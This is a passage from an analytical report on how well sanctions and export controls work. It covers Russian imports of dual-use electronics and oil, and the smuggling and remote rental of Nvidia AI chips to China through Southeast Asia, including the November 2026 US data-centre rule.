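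- **China and Hong Kong.** Germany's foreign ministry, which The Cipher Brief cites, says that up to 80% of Russia's sanctions evasion now involves Chinese entities. Hong Kong keeps its own trade statistics, so a count of exports from mainland China would miss chips that a Hong Kong dealer sent to Russia.

If smaller intermediaries gave up while Chinese ones expanded, China's share would have risen even if the total fell. The 80% figure therefore can't show whether Russia received more or less. A stronger test would compare goods that depend heavily on bank finance with goods that don't, before and after December 2023. If the order worked through banks, total imports of the finance-dependent goods should have fallen further.

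### Battlefield electronics

The goods that matter most to Russia's war are a small part of this trade. The EU and its partners list 50 product groups, including microelectronics and navigation equipment, that Russia uses in its weapons. Ito estimates that the sanctions reduced the EU's direct exports of these high-priority goods to Russia by 93%, compared with 73% for all the sanctioned goods he studied.

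Russia's total imports of such goods fell much less. Russia imported an average of $2.2 billion of dual-use products a month between January and September 2021, according to Re:Russia, an analysis site. Purchases then rose to $2.9 billion in January 2022, apparently because Russia was stocking up. They fell by 50% in the first months of the war, then began to recover in the second half of 2022 with the help of Chinese front companies and false transit.

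Stockpiling had raised imports in January, so if they fell by half from that level, they were about a third below the 2021 average. Russia could use its stocks while it looked for new suppliers, so the shortage may have affected the military less than the import figures suggest.

By 2023 the trade was large again. Re:Russia (2024) reported that Russia imported $8.77 billion of military goods and $22.23 billion of critical components in the first ten months of that year. Imports of critical components also averaged about $2.2 billion a month, although this figure may not cover the same products as the 2021 average. The military goods included $2.06 billion of semiconductors and $2.76 billion of communications equipment. About 41% of the military goods came from Chinese producers and 25.5% from American ones, even though direct sales from the United States were illegal.

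Egorov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a more careful method. The sanctions reduced imports of sanctioned products on average, but not of the critical components that go directly into weapons. Imports of those components from countries friendly to Russia rose relative to imports of other goods.

These parts would likely be the hardest to stop because they are small and easy to carry, and distributors around the world stock many of them. Chips also make up a small share of a missile's cost, so its maker can accept a large increase in their price. A ban that greatly reduces imports of German lorries may therefore do little to reduce imports of microcontrollers.

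Russia paid more for sanctioned goods. The Cipher Brief reports that Chinese suppliers charged an 87% markup on them between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for other suppliers. As with aircraft parts, the value of imports could therefore recover fully even if the quantity stayed substantially lower. The figure covers sanctioned goods in general, and prices for particular chips may have risen by more or less. *Decision to leave* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2024) used records of individual Russian imports and found sizeable price increases for goods that came through intermediaries, especially Western-branded dual-use goods.

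Most of these findings cover only the period up to the end of 2023, before the pressure on banks and intermediary countries increased. The 92% fall that Scheckenhofer and colleagues found in early 2024 may mean that Russia has since lost most of its supply of EU-made military goods, but it would not have lost Chinese-made electronics in the same way. Whether the total quantity of usable components fell depends on how well Chinese parts can replace Western ones, which trade values don't measure.

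### Crude oil

Sanctions on electronics try to stop goods from reaching Russia. Sanctions on crude oil target Russia's exports, partly to reduce the money it earns, as *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia* (Simola, 2026) explains. In December 2022, the EU stopped buying seaborne Russian crude. On the same day, the G7 countries barred their companies from shipping or insuring Russian crude sold above a price cap.

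Russian oil shipments largely moved to other markets, according to research by Tania Babina and colleagues that Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2023) cite in an earlier version of their paper. India and China bought much of the oil that Europe stopped buying. Redirecting the oil was easy because different refineries can often use the same crude, and because the new buyers were not breaking their own laws. Russia needed shippers willing to make longer voyages, but it did not need to hide the oil's destination.

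The G7 wanted the price cap to reduce Russia's earnings on each barrel while keeping the oil flowing, since a large drop in supply would have raised world prices. The small fall in volume therefore doesn't show that the cap failed. A proposed ban on Western maritime services for Russian oil would aim to reduce export volumes as well as revenue. In mid-2026 the EU had postponed the ban but not abandoned it, partly because of the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, according to KSE Institute's *2026 Mid Year Assessment* (2026). Greece and Malta, which have large shipping industries, also opposed it.

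Some Russian oil still reached Europe after being refined in other countries. The original bans covered Russian crude and oil products but allowed fuel that third-country refineries had made from Russian crude. KSE Institute reports that the EU and Britain were still working to close this loophole in 2026. Customs officers can't tell by looking at the fuel where its crude came from, so they have to rely on the refinery's records.

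### The UAE's 2007 export-control law

Long before the UAE became a hub for trade with Russia, Iranian buyers used trading companies in Dubai to get goods that Western suppliers couldn't sell to Iran. In 2007, under pressure from the United States, the UAE passed a law letting it restrict exports and re-exports of sensitive goods. Unlike the EU's ban on transit through Russia, this control depended on the transit country to apply it.

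Testing the law's effect would require data on Iran's imports of the controlled goods from all countries, before and after 2007, and a comparison with similar goods that the law didn't cover. Even then, the effect would be hard to isolate, because the UN Security Council imposed its first sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme in December 2006 and tightened them in March 2007. Imports of sensitive goods might therefore have fallen without any change in Dubai.

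The UAE's export-control law had been in force for almost 15 years when Russia invaded Ukraine, but it did not stop the UAE's exports of electronic components to Russia from multiplying. The UAE could have used its export-control powers against this trade, but it had not joined the Western sanctions, and a transit country still has to decide which destinations to restrict.

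## Has enforcement in Southeast Asia reduced the flow of AI chips to China?

Malaysia has gone further than the UAE did over trade with Russia by applying export controls to a particular trade that the United States wants to stop. Since July 14, 2025, companies have needed a permit to send high-performance US AI chips out of the country. Singapore has charged server buyers with fraud, and US prosecutors have charged people who allegedly sent servers to China through the region. These actions have probably disrupted some smugglers, but the public evidence can't show whether fewer chips now reach China.

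### From fraud charges to airport seizures

Singapore acted first, and by March 2025 it had charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about who would use their equipment, in deals worth about $390 million (Fortune, 2025). Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls but does prosecute fraud under its own law, according to a home affairs ministry statement reported by Outlook India. The charges therefore concern what buyers told their suppliers, not the export itself.

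Prosecutors in the Singapore case have since charged four companies, in July 2026, and an executive, in November, whose two firms had bought 917 servers from one of those companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Prosecutors allege that the two firms had reason to believe the servers were linked to crime. Investigators have not established that the servers reached China.

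Malaysia's rule took effect the day the government announced it. Exporters must notify the trade ministry at least 30 days before shipping AI chips and report any reasonable suspicion of misuse, according to Bloomberg's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025). The rule also covers chips that only pass through Malaysia. But Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*, so a company can lawfully build up a large stock there, and the rule then works only if someone notices when the chips leave.

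US prosecutors announced the largest case in March 2026. They charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. Super Micro is not a defendant and says it is cooperating, as Skye Jacobs reported in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*. The $2.5 billion in that headline is the value of everything the Southeast Asian company allegedly bought in 2024 and 2025. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* reports that the indictment describes at least $510 million of servers going to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025. Prosecutors allege that most of the company's other purchases also went to China, so the alleged total diverted there lies between the two figures.

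Malaysian customs then made two large seizures at Kuala Lumpur's main airport. On June 5, 2026, officers found 72 servers worth about $13 million, declared as computer parts, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). On October 15, they found another 30, worth about $12.2 million. The customs department believes one syndicate was behind both shipments and three other attempts, Associated Press (2026) reported. Both shipments came from one Asian country and were bound for another, but the department has not named either country.

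The table lists the date of each case alongside the period when the goods moved. No court has yet upheld the charges.

| Case | Became public | Goods moved | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers (US charges) | March 2026 | 2024–25 | $2.5bn bought, at least $510m allegedly diverted |
| First airport seizure (Malaysia) | June 2026 | June 2026 | $13m |
| Earthmade Computer (US charges) | October 2026 | 2023–24 | Over $300m |
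| Second airport seizure (Malaysia) | October 2026 | October 2026 | $12.2m |
| Server purchases (Singapore charges) | November 2026 | May 2024–February 2025 | 917 servers |
| Gigabyte rack found in Shanghai | November 2026 | Late 2025 or later | 72 chips |

Prosecutors usually bring charges a year or more after the goods have moved. The sales in the table's Earthmade and Singapore cases ended before Malaysia introduced its permits, as did the only Super Micro shipments that prosecutors have dated precisely. The small number of known cases from after July 2025 is weak evidence that smuggling fell, because investigators may not have found the later ones yet.

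### The rack in Shanghai

The last case in the table is the clearest public sign that hardware sold to a Malaysian buyer reached China after the permit rule. The hardware was a GB300 NVL72, a cabinet-sized system with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper. A Shanghai company offered the system as collateral for a 96 million yuan loan (about $14 million), and Bloomberg found its serial number in the loan documents, as Sehjal Gupta describes in *Nvidia Blackwell servers identified at Shanghai data center*.

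Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that assembled the rack, said on November 30, 2026 that it had shipped the rack to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 and did not know how it had reached Shanghai, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* adds that Gigabyte had supplied the rack as a sample unit and that the customer had signed an agreement not to resell it to restricted destinations. Gigabyte has not named the customer. It says the customer is not one of the seven firms in Southeast Asia that the United States blacklisted in November, according to Newsbricks' *Gigabyte AI Server With 72 Nvidia Chips Found in China*.

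One rack is weak evidence about the volume of chips reaching China, but it shows that a large, heavy system with a traceable serial number could reach a Chinese data centre, which Nvidia's chief executive had suggested would be difficult. The loan documents don't show when the rack left Malaysia or which countries it passed through. It came to light because its new owner wanted to borrow money, not because of a check at any border.

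Malaysia's government seems to know little about who holds such equipment. On the day of Gigabyte's statement, the trade minister urged Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers so that officials could monitor what happened to the chips. Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2026) describes a similar problem in Singapore, where officials regulate the entry and exit of goods fairly well but have limited information about goods in local warehouses.

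### The Megaspeed allegations

The largest allegation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that C4ADS, citing press reports, calls the biggest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. In 2026, the technology news site The Information alleged that a network of companies including Megaspeed had helped move about 240,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. According to Outlook India, Reuters said it could not independently verify the allegation.

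Megaspeed denies any illegal transfers and says on-site inspections by US officials, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia found no evidence of violations, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia business partner Megaspeed denies 'illegal transfer of AI chips' to China*. The Malaysian ministry said in November 2026 that its visits were routine monitoring and did not clear any company, though Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there was no indication that Megaspeed's chips had left the country. The United States blacklisted Megaspeed and several related firms later that month because of the risk of diversion. A listing restricts what suppliers can sell to a company but is not a court finding that it broke the law.

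The $7.5 billion figure may greatly overstate what reached China. According to the Indian newspaper Mint, it includes $4.6 billion of chips imported through Megaspeed and $2 billion routed through its Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, which leaves about $0.9 billion from other sources. But $4.6 billion is also the reported value of everything Megaspeed imported, and some of that hardware was evidently still in its data centres. Press reports quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) say that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and that Nvidia later catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

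That leaves about 50,000 chips unaccounted for, or 37% of Megaspeed's imports. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, values them at roughly $1.7 billion. Some could have been in storage or on their way to a site when Nvidia counted, and Epoch AI acknowledges that none may have been diverted.

In December 2026, Reuters reported a still larger figure, $13.3 billion of agreements described in internal Megaspeed documents. That sum includes loans, advance payments and amendments to earlier contracts, and Reuters could not establish how much of the business went ahead (Vedomosti, 2026). The largest customers included a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which did not respond to a request for comment. At least two of its biggest transactions amended an agreement to supply computing power, and supplying computing power would not require any chips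 to enter China. According to Dnews' *Αποκάλυψη Reuters*, the documents don't show that the hardware went to China.

### How many chips have smugglers moved?

CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips to China in total in 2024, with a 90% range of 20,000 to 800,000. It drew on press reports and evidence such as a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, which found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. Listings that gave the seller's stock averaged about 1,200 chips for complete servers and 400 for loose cards. This implied that sellers held around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

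Epoch AI published a broader estimate in April 2026, measured in H100-equivalents, which count a newer, faster chip as more than one H100. It estimated the total from both the supply and demand sides of the trade.

The first approach starts with chips leaving lawful supply chains. Epoch AI added up public smuggling allegations from 2024 and 2025, which covered about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered this total to allow for false or exaggerated claims and raised it to allow for undiscovered smuggling. The adjustment for undiscovered smuggling matters far more. If 150,000 discovered chips are a quarter of the total, smugglers moved 600,000. If they are a tenth, the total is 1.5 million, and if they are four-fifths, it is less than 190,000. Epoch AI used a median detection rate of about 25%, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud because nobody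 knows the rate for chips.

The second approach starts with sales inside China, where trading in these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year. It then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports.

The first approach gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents up to the end of 2025, and the second gave 700,000. Epoch AI's combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's total AI computing power.

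| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, June 2025 | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |
| The Information, 2026 (one alleged network) | From 2023 | 240,000 chips | None given |

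The first three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started with the CNAS figure for 2024 and projected it forward, and Epoch AI modelled its second approach on CNAS's work. Epoch AI also used several of the same press reports in both of its approaches. The Information's figure should not be added to any of them, because the broader estimates may already include many of the same chips.

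C4ADS reported a much smaller figure in September 2026 because it counted only shipments it could find in documents. It found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. One Hong Kong importer accounted for $8.7 million of trade on one day in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the flow. They are better evidence that particular routes existed than of how much moved along them.

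Nvidia has disputed that diversion happens on a large scale. In July 2025 it told the Financial Times that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". It has since said it follows US export rules and is cooperating with investigations in Congress.

### Chips that stayed in Malaysia

Malaysia's imports of AI hardware rose quickly before it introduced permits, and many observers suspected smuggling. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia were worth $3.4 million in March 2023, $402 million in March 2024 and $1.87 billion in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of GPUs in the first four months of 2025, more than in the whole of 2024, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025), which used Taiwanese data posted online.

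These records are weak evidence about smuggling. The customs category for computer systems includes cheap laptops as well as AI servers, and TrendForce's March 2025 total for what appears to be the same category is noticeably higher, at $2.4 billion. Even a perfect count would show only what entered Malaysia, where companies had lawful uses for many chips.

Data centres are the most important of these. They accounted for 95.8 billion ringgit of approved investment in the first half of 2026, or 44% of the national total, compared with 1.25 billion ringgit in 2021, according to The Straits Times. People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Chinese demand for remote access can therefore increase Malaysia's chip imports even if none of those chips are shipped on to China.

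The imports were not obviously too large for Malaysia's data centres to use. At about $34,000 per chip, the average for Megaspeed's imports, $6.45 billion buys about 190,000 chips. If each needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, they need about 380 megawatts in total, roughly a quarter of the capacity that Malaysia had by late 2026. Capacity was smaller in early 2025 and much of it runs other kinds of computer, so this rough calculation doesn't prove that the chips stayed.

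Companies also build servers in Malaysia. The Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn began assembling server racks in the southern state of Johor in 2023, and Super Micro started shipping from a new plant there at the end of 2024, with capacity for up to 5,000 racks a month, according to TrendForce (2025). Chips can therefore enter Malaysia as parts and leave inside finished servers for customers in countries that face no restrictions. This trade is not diversion, but it adds to Malaysia's imports and exports.

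### Did the permit rule cut arrivals?

In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. This $3.2 billion gap is the reverse of the one for European goods bound for Central Asia, which were recorded on departure but not on arrival.

Smuggling would explain this pattern. An exporter breaking Malaysian or US rules has good reason to disguise a shipment, while a Chinese importer has much less, since receiving the chips is legal in China. But legal trade could also explain some of the gap, because customs agencies generally record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they are going. If a company assembles an ordinary server in Johor and sells it through Hong Kong, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to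 Hong Kong.

The gap can be used to estimate roughly how much the permit rule could have achieved. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 and 2025 is 466,000 smuggled chips, worth about $16 billion at $34,000 each. If the whole gap consists of smuggled chips, Malaysia's share of the flow was about a fifth (45% with Epoch AI's low estimate, 9% with its high one). If the share was one-fifth, closing the Malaysian route completely would have reduced arrivals by 20% if none of that trade had moved to other routes, and by 6% if 70% of it had. Malaysia's true share could be larger, since the gap misses servers that entered China under a false description.

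These totals combine 18 months before the rule with less than six months after it, so they can't show whether it worked. A monthly series might, but even that would be hard to interpret because so much else changed at about the same time:

- **The AI Diffusion Rule.** Companies expected new US limits on May 15, 2025 and had reason to buy early. Malaysian imports could therefore have fallen in the following months whether or not smuggling did.
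- **The H20.** The United States restricted this weaker Nvidia chip, designed for the Chinese market, in April 2025 and said in July that it would allow sales again. That was the month of Malaysia's rule, and Epoch AI notes that the news seemed to reduce demand for smuggled chips. China then restricted H20 imports itself, which may have raised demand again.
- **The H200.** US policy allowed licensed sales to China from January 2026, so some buyers may have decided to wait for lawful supplies.

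Epoch AI's median estimate rises from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, so the flow probably grew a great deal, but annual totals can't show whether it fell after July. Epoch AI also divides 2025 into shorter periods, but this division relies on assumptions about how sellers responded to the H20 restrictions, and it had fewer reports on the number of sellers than for 2024. A fall in its figures late in the year would partly reflect those assumptions.

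### Prices on the Chinese market

Prices could help show whether the permit rule made chips scarcer in China, but the best published figure comes from just before the rule. The Financial Times reported that Chinese distributors sold at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips in three months of 2025. A ready-to-use rack cost about $489,000, roughly 50% more than similar products in the United States, according to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion*. One distributor said there was no shortage.

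Other deals suggest that the premium varied a lot. In one case on Epoch AI's list, chips with a manufacturer's price of about $180 million sold for $230 million, a markup of 28%. In another, $50 million of chips sold for $103 million.

A 50% premium could have reduced purchases substantially even though chips were easy to find. Purchases would fall by 18% with a demand elasticity of −0.5 and by 56% with an elasticity of −2. Nobody has measured the elasticity for Chinese AI companies. The premium also reflects the effect of all the export controls together, and sellers were charging it before Malaysia introduced its permits.

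Nobody seems to have published a comparable price from after July 2025. The nearest evidence is from C4ADS, which found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. That is about $30,000 each, but prices vary widely by model, and the buyers obtained these chips as part of larger contracts. The purchases show that restricted chips were still on sale after the rule. Some may already have been in China, since dealers can keep selling from stock for months after new supplies stop.

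### Signs of movement to other countries

Smugglers already had alternatives when Malaysia introduced its permits in July 2025. C4ADS identified shipments through Vietnam and India from 2023 to 2025. But it has not published enough detail to show whether traffic through those countries grew after the permits were introduced, and the Indian government has not confirmed any large smuggling case involving India.

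There is even less evidence for other places. Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026, according to shipping records that Reuters reviewed, but importing chips for a data centre is not diversion. The US licence rule of November 2026 covers Thailand and four other countries, which shows that US officials were worried about Thailand but doesn't measure any movement there. Many of the servers start out in Taiwan, which has introduced export controls similar to Malaysia's, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*.

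A proper test would apply the method of Barbaglia and colleagues to monthly trade in AI servers before and after July 2025. If the rule only displaced the trade, China's imports from Malaysia would fall and its imports from the other countries would rise by a similar amount. False customs declarations and the growth of data centres in the same countries would weaken the test.

The airport seizures are evidence that smuggling did not move entirely to other countries. Eleven and 15 months after the Malaysian government began requiring permits, a syndicate was apparently still flying servers into Kuala Lumpur to send them on. It would probably have moved to another country if that had been cheap and easy, but it may instead have stayed because it thought Malaysian customs would rarely open a box.

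Prosecutions could reduce the flow more than permit requirements do if a few large intermediaries handle most of the trade. The Super Micro and Megaspeed allegations account for 89% of the computing power in the cases on Epoch AI's list. It should take longer to replace a company that can order billions of dollars of servers from major manufacturers without arousing suspicion than to reroute shipments through another airport. Epoch AI suggests that the recent disruption of several major operations may have reduced diversion.

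The known cases may give a misleading picture of the whole trade, because a billion-dollar scheme leaves more records than a dealer moving a few dozen chips, so investigators are more likely to find it. In 2024, reporters at the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times each found roughly 70 to 100 Chinese sellers, many of them small. Removing a handful of large suppliers would hurt these sellers if most of them relied on those suppliers, but not if they had their own sources.

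### What $25 million of seizures can prove

The network behind the two airport shipments has lost over $25 million of hardware, according to Tom's Hardware. Nearly all of that came from those two shipments, in June and October 2026, rather than from the other three attempts. The total is about 0.3% of the $7.5 billion that The Information alleges one network moved.

The share of smuggled chips that Malaysia catches can't be calculated, because nobody knows how much passed through the country in 2026. Customs caught 25% of the total if another $75 million got through that year, but only 0.5% if $5 billion did. Dividing the seizures by the alleged $7.5 billion gives 0.3%, but the seizures took place in 2026 and most of the $7.5 billion moved between 2023 and 2025. The $7.5 billion figure is also unverified and covers a different set of companies and more than one country.

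Seizures can still discourage smugglers if they happen often enough. Suppose that a smuggler pays $100 for hardware and sells it in China for $150, in line with the premium that the Financial Times reported. Ignoring other costs, the smuggler breaks even when:

150 × (1 − share seized) = 100

Smuggling would stay profitable until authorities seized one-third of the chips. Brokers, freight and the risk of prison lower that threshold. The executive charged in Singapore in November faces up to 10 years in prison on each of 41 charges, which may deter others more than losing a shipment would. But if seizures made chips scarcer in China, the price would rise and smugglers could lose more of them and still profit.

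Customs officers can also use a seizure to find the people behind the shipment, which could matter more than the value of the servers. Malaysian investigators have questioned the local company that handled the October shipment. They have not said publicly who sent either shipment, who was due to receive it, or whether the syndicate is still operating.

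## What changes when chips can be rented abroad?

If Malaysian customs officers seize a Chinese company's servers at the airport, the company may not need to replace them, because it can rent similar chips in a Malaysian data centre. Customs will have nothing to inspect because no chips leave the country. Since November 19, 2026, US rules have been intended to limit this remote access as well as shipments.

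### From imports to rentals

A cloud company outside China buys and installs servers, and a Chinese customer rents some of the capacity over the internet, perhaps a whole cluster for several years. The chips do the same work as they would in Shanghai, but their owner can cut off the customer's access at any time.

Suppose border checks stop 1,000 chips a month from reaching China, and the intended buyers rent 800 similar chips in Malaysia instead. Imports fall by 1,000 chips, but Chinese firms lose the computing power of only 200. Displacement is 80%, even though no chips are smuggled by another route.

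As US controls tightened, companies built data centres in Southeast Asia to serve Chinese customers. The National Law Review notes that the licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered firms, in force since late 2023, did not expressly mention renting. Many companies therefore assumed they could lawfully rent chips to a Chinese customer that could not buy them.

BIS repeated the requirement in guidance on May 31, 2026 (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026), but left this gap open. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

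### How much computing power do Chinese firms rent?

The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, projects that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (reported in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). The Hutong Research analyst's estimate is similar, at roughly 30%. Neither figure is an official count, and the 2027 projection may not account for the new US rule.

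Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power implies a total of around 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The rented share would then be about 500,000 H100-equivalents if that total includes rented capacity, or 670,000 if it doesn't. This calculation is rough because it applies a share for late 2026 to a total for late 2025, but it suggests that Chinese firms may rent about as much computing power abroad as they have obtained through smuggling.

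Much of the rented capacity is in Southeast Asia, especially Malaysia and Indonesia, but nobody seems to have published a reliable breakdown by country. People in the industry estimate that half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. If that is right, those 700 megawatts could power up to 350,000 AI chips at 2 kilowatts per chip, though some of the capacity must run other kinds of computer.

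Nvidia's revenue in Singapore is a much worse guide because, as with the earlier billing figures, most of the chips may have gone elsewhere. Its subsidiary there booked $104 billion in 2025, 72% more than the year before, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*.

### Licences for five countries

The November rule has two main parts. The first requires a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to move them within those countries. BIS chose the five because it considers the risk of diversion there unusually high.

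BIS will review applications case by case. According to the National Law Review (2026), it will consider how well each country's export controls work and how closely its government cooperates with US enforcement. A host government that ignores diversion could therefore make it harder for its data centres to buy chips. Armenia and Kyrgyzstan had almost the opposite incentive when trade with Russia was boosting their economies.

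Recipients don't need a licence if they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in the United States. In exchange, the supplier must send BIS a monthly report naming the companies involved, the destination, and the type and number of chips. In Malaysia, officials apparently don't know who holds much of the equipment. The reports could provide some of this information, but they won't cover companies that get licences instead.

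The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). A separate licence requirement applies to the United Arab Emirates, and BIS will normally approve applications under it.

### A worldwide limit on data centres

The rule's other main part is an end-use control, so whether a supplier needs a licence depends on how the chips will be used. A supplier needs one if it knows the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere outside the United States, that gives certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or any of more than 20 other places under US arms embargoes, including Russia and Iran.

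An H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Dividing the limit of 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so a data centre exceeds the limit with its 758th H100. The National Law Review published the same calculation for newer hardware.

| Hardware | TPP of each unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
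| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Four racks like the one found in Shanghai would exceed the new limit. At 2 kilowatts per chip, 758 H100s need only about 1.5 megawatts, while in May 2025 guidance BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new limit.

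Companies could still do useful work below the limit, but they would struggle to train the largest models. If each H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 757 of them would need more than ten years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold that the AI Diffusion Rule used for model weights.

Suppliers must obtain details of how the data centre checks its customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control any of them, and they can't avoid the control by not asking. If the data centre refuses to answer, or can't, BIS will presume that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

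The control also applies after delivery. If a data centre starts renting more than the permitted amount to Chinese firms, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs a licence, even though the chips haven't moved. WilmerHale notes that this part of the rule has no exemption for data centres run by US companies.

BIS also says its 2023 rule already required suppliers to get a licence if a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre, meaning it used more than half of the computing power. This test and the 12 million TPP limit cover different rentals. A Chinese company that rents 600 of a data centre's 1,000 H100s is the main user, although its 9.5 million TPP is below the limit. If it rents 1,000 H100s in a data centre with 10,000, it exceeds the limit but uses only a tenth of the capacity.

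### Splitting demand to stay below the limit

A Chinese company could avoid the limit by splitting its rentals across several data centres. If it rented 700 H100s at each of five sites, each site would provide about 11.1 million TPP, just under the limit, but together they would provide 55.4 million.

The rule addresses this by adding up the capacity of "linked data centers", which are sites that share computing resources or workloads as if they were one. A digital connection is enough, even without a dedicated cable. If the company trains one model across all five sites, they probably count as linked, and their combined capacity is more than four times the limit. The sites probably don't count as linked if the company rents them from five unrelated providers and runs separate jobs at each.

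Splitting is therefore more useful for answering users' requests than for training a large model, which requires many chips to exchange data constantly. A few chips can usually handle each request, so a company could spread this work across unconnected sites. But replacing 500,000 H100-equivalents this way would take about 660 unconnected data centres, each just below the limit.

That number assumes the limit applies to all of a data centre's Chinese customers combined, which is how WilmerHale describes it. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) instead advises data centres to track the total for each group of related customers. If BIS applied the limit separately to each group, one large data centre could serve many Chinese customers without a licence, as long as no group exceeded the limit.

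A company could also hide who it is. The rule covers foreign subsidiaries and customers from other countries that train models for a Chinese company, and the ownership checks are meant to catch companies that restructure or spin off a business to avoid the rule. But the data centre has to discover these connections, and may lose a valuable customer by doing so. A broker who resells capacity makes the real user harder to identify, and Katten lists opaque resellers among the main risks for data centres.

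The exemption for "commercial recommender systems" may be another weak point. These systems rank or suggest products and content, such as videos on a social media site. A data centre that serves only these systems can provide them with unlimited computing power, as long as the supplier reports it to BIS. The same chips can also train a language model, so someone would have to check how the customer uses them. Katten notes that the rule's introduction contradicts the exemption by saying that data centres serving recommender systems will need a licence after 90 days.

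### Why the two parts affect displacement differently

Because the licence covers five countries, a supplier cannot avoid it by switching from Malaysia to Thailand. But a cloud company could build in a sixth country and serve the same Chinese customers from there. Distance matters less for computing than for freight, because engineers in Shanghai can train a model on chips in Norway almost as easily as in Johor. The new location would need buildings, electricity and chips, so the move could be slow unless it already has spare capacity.

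The worldwide limit tries to cover all of these routes at once, since it depends on who uses the chips and not where they are. To see how much this could matter, suppose that 80% of the computing power Chinese firms rent abroad is in the five countries and that licensing stops 90% of it. If 70% of the lost capacity reappears elsewhere, the net reduction in rented computing power is:

0.8 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.7) = 21.6%

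If the worldwide limit lowers displacement to 30%, the reduction rises to 50.4%. These inputs are only illustrative. If rented chips provide a quarter of China's total computing power, the total would fall by about 5% in the first case and 13% in the second, assuming firms didn't replace the lost capacity in other ways.

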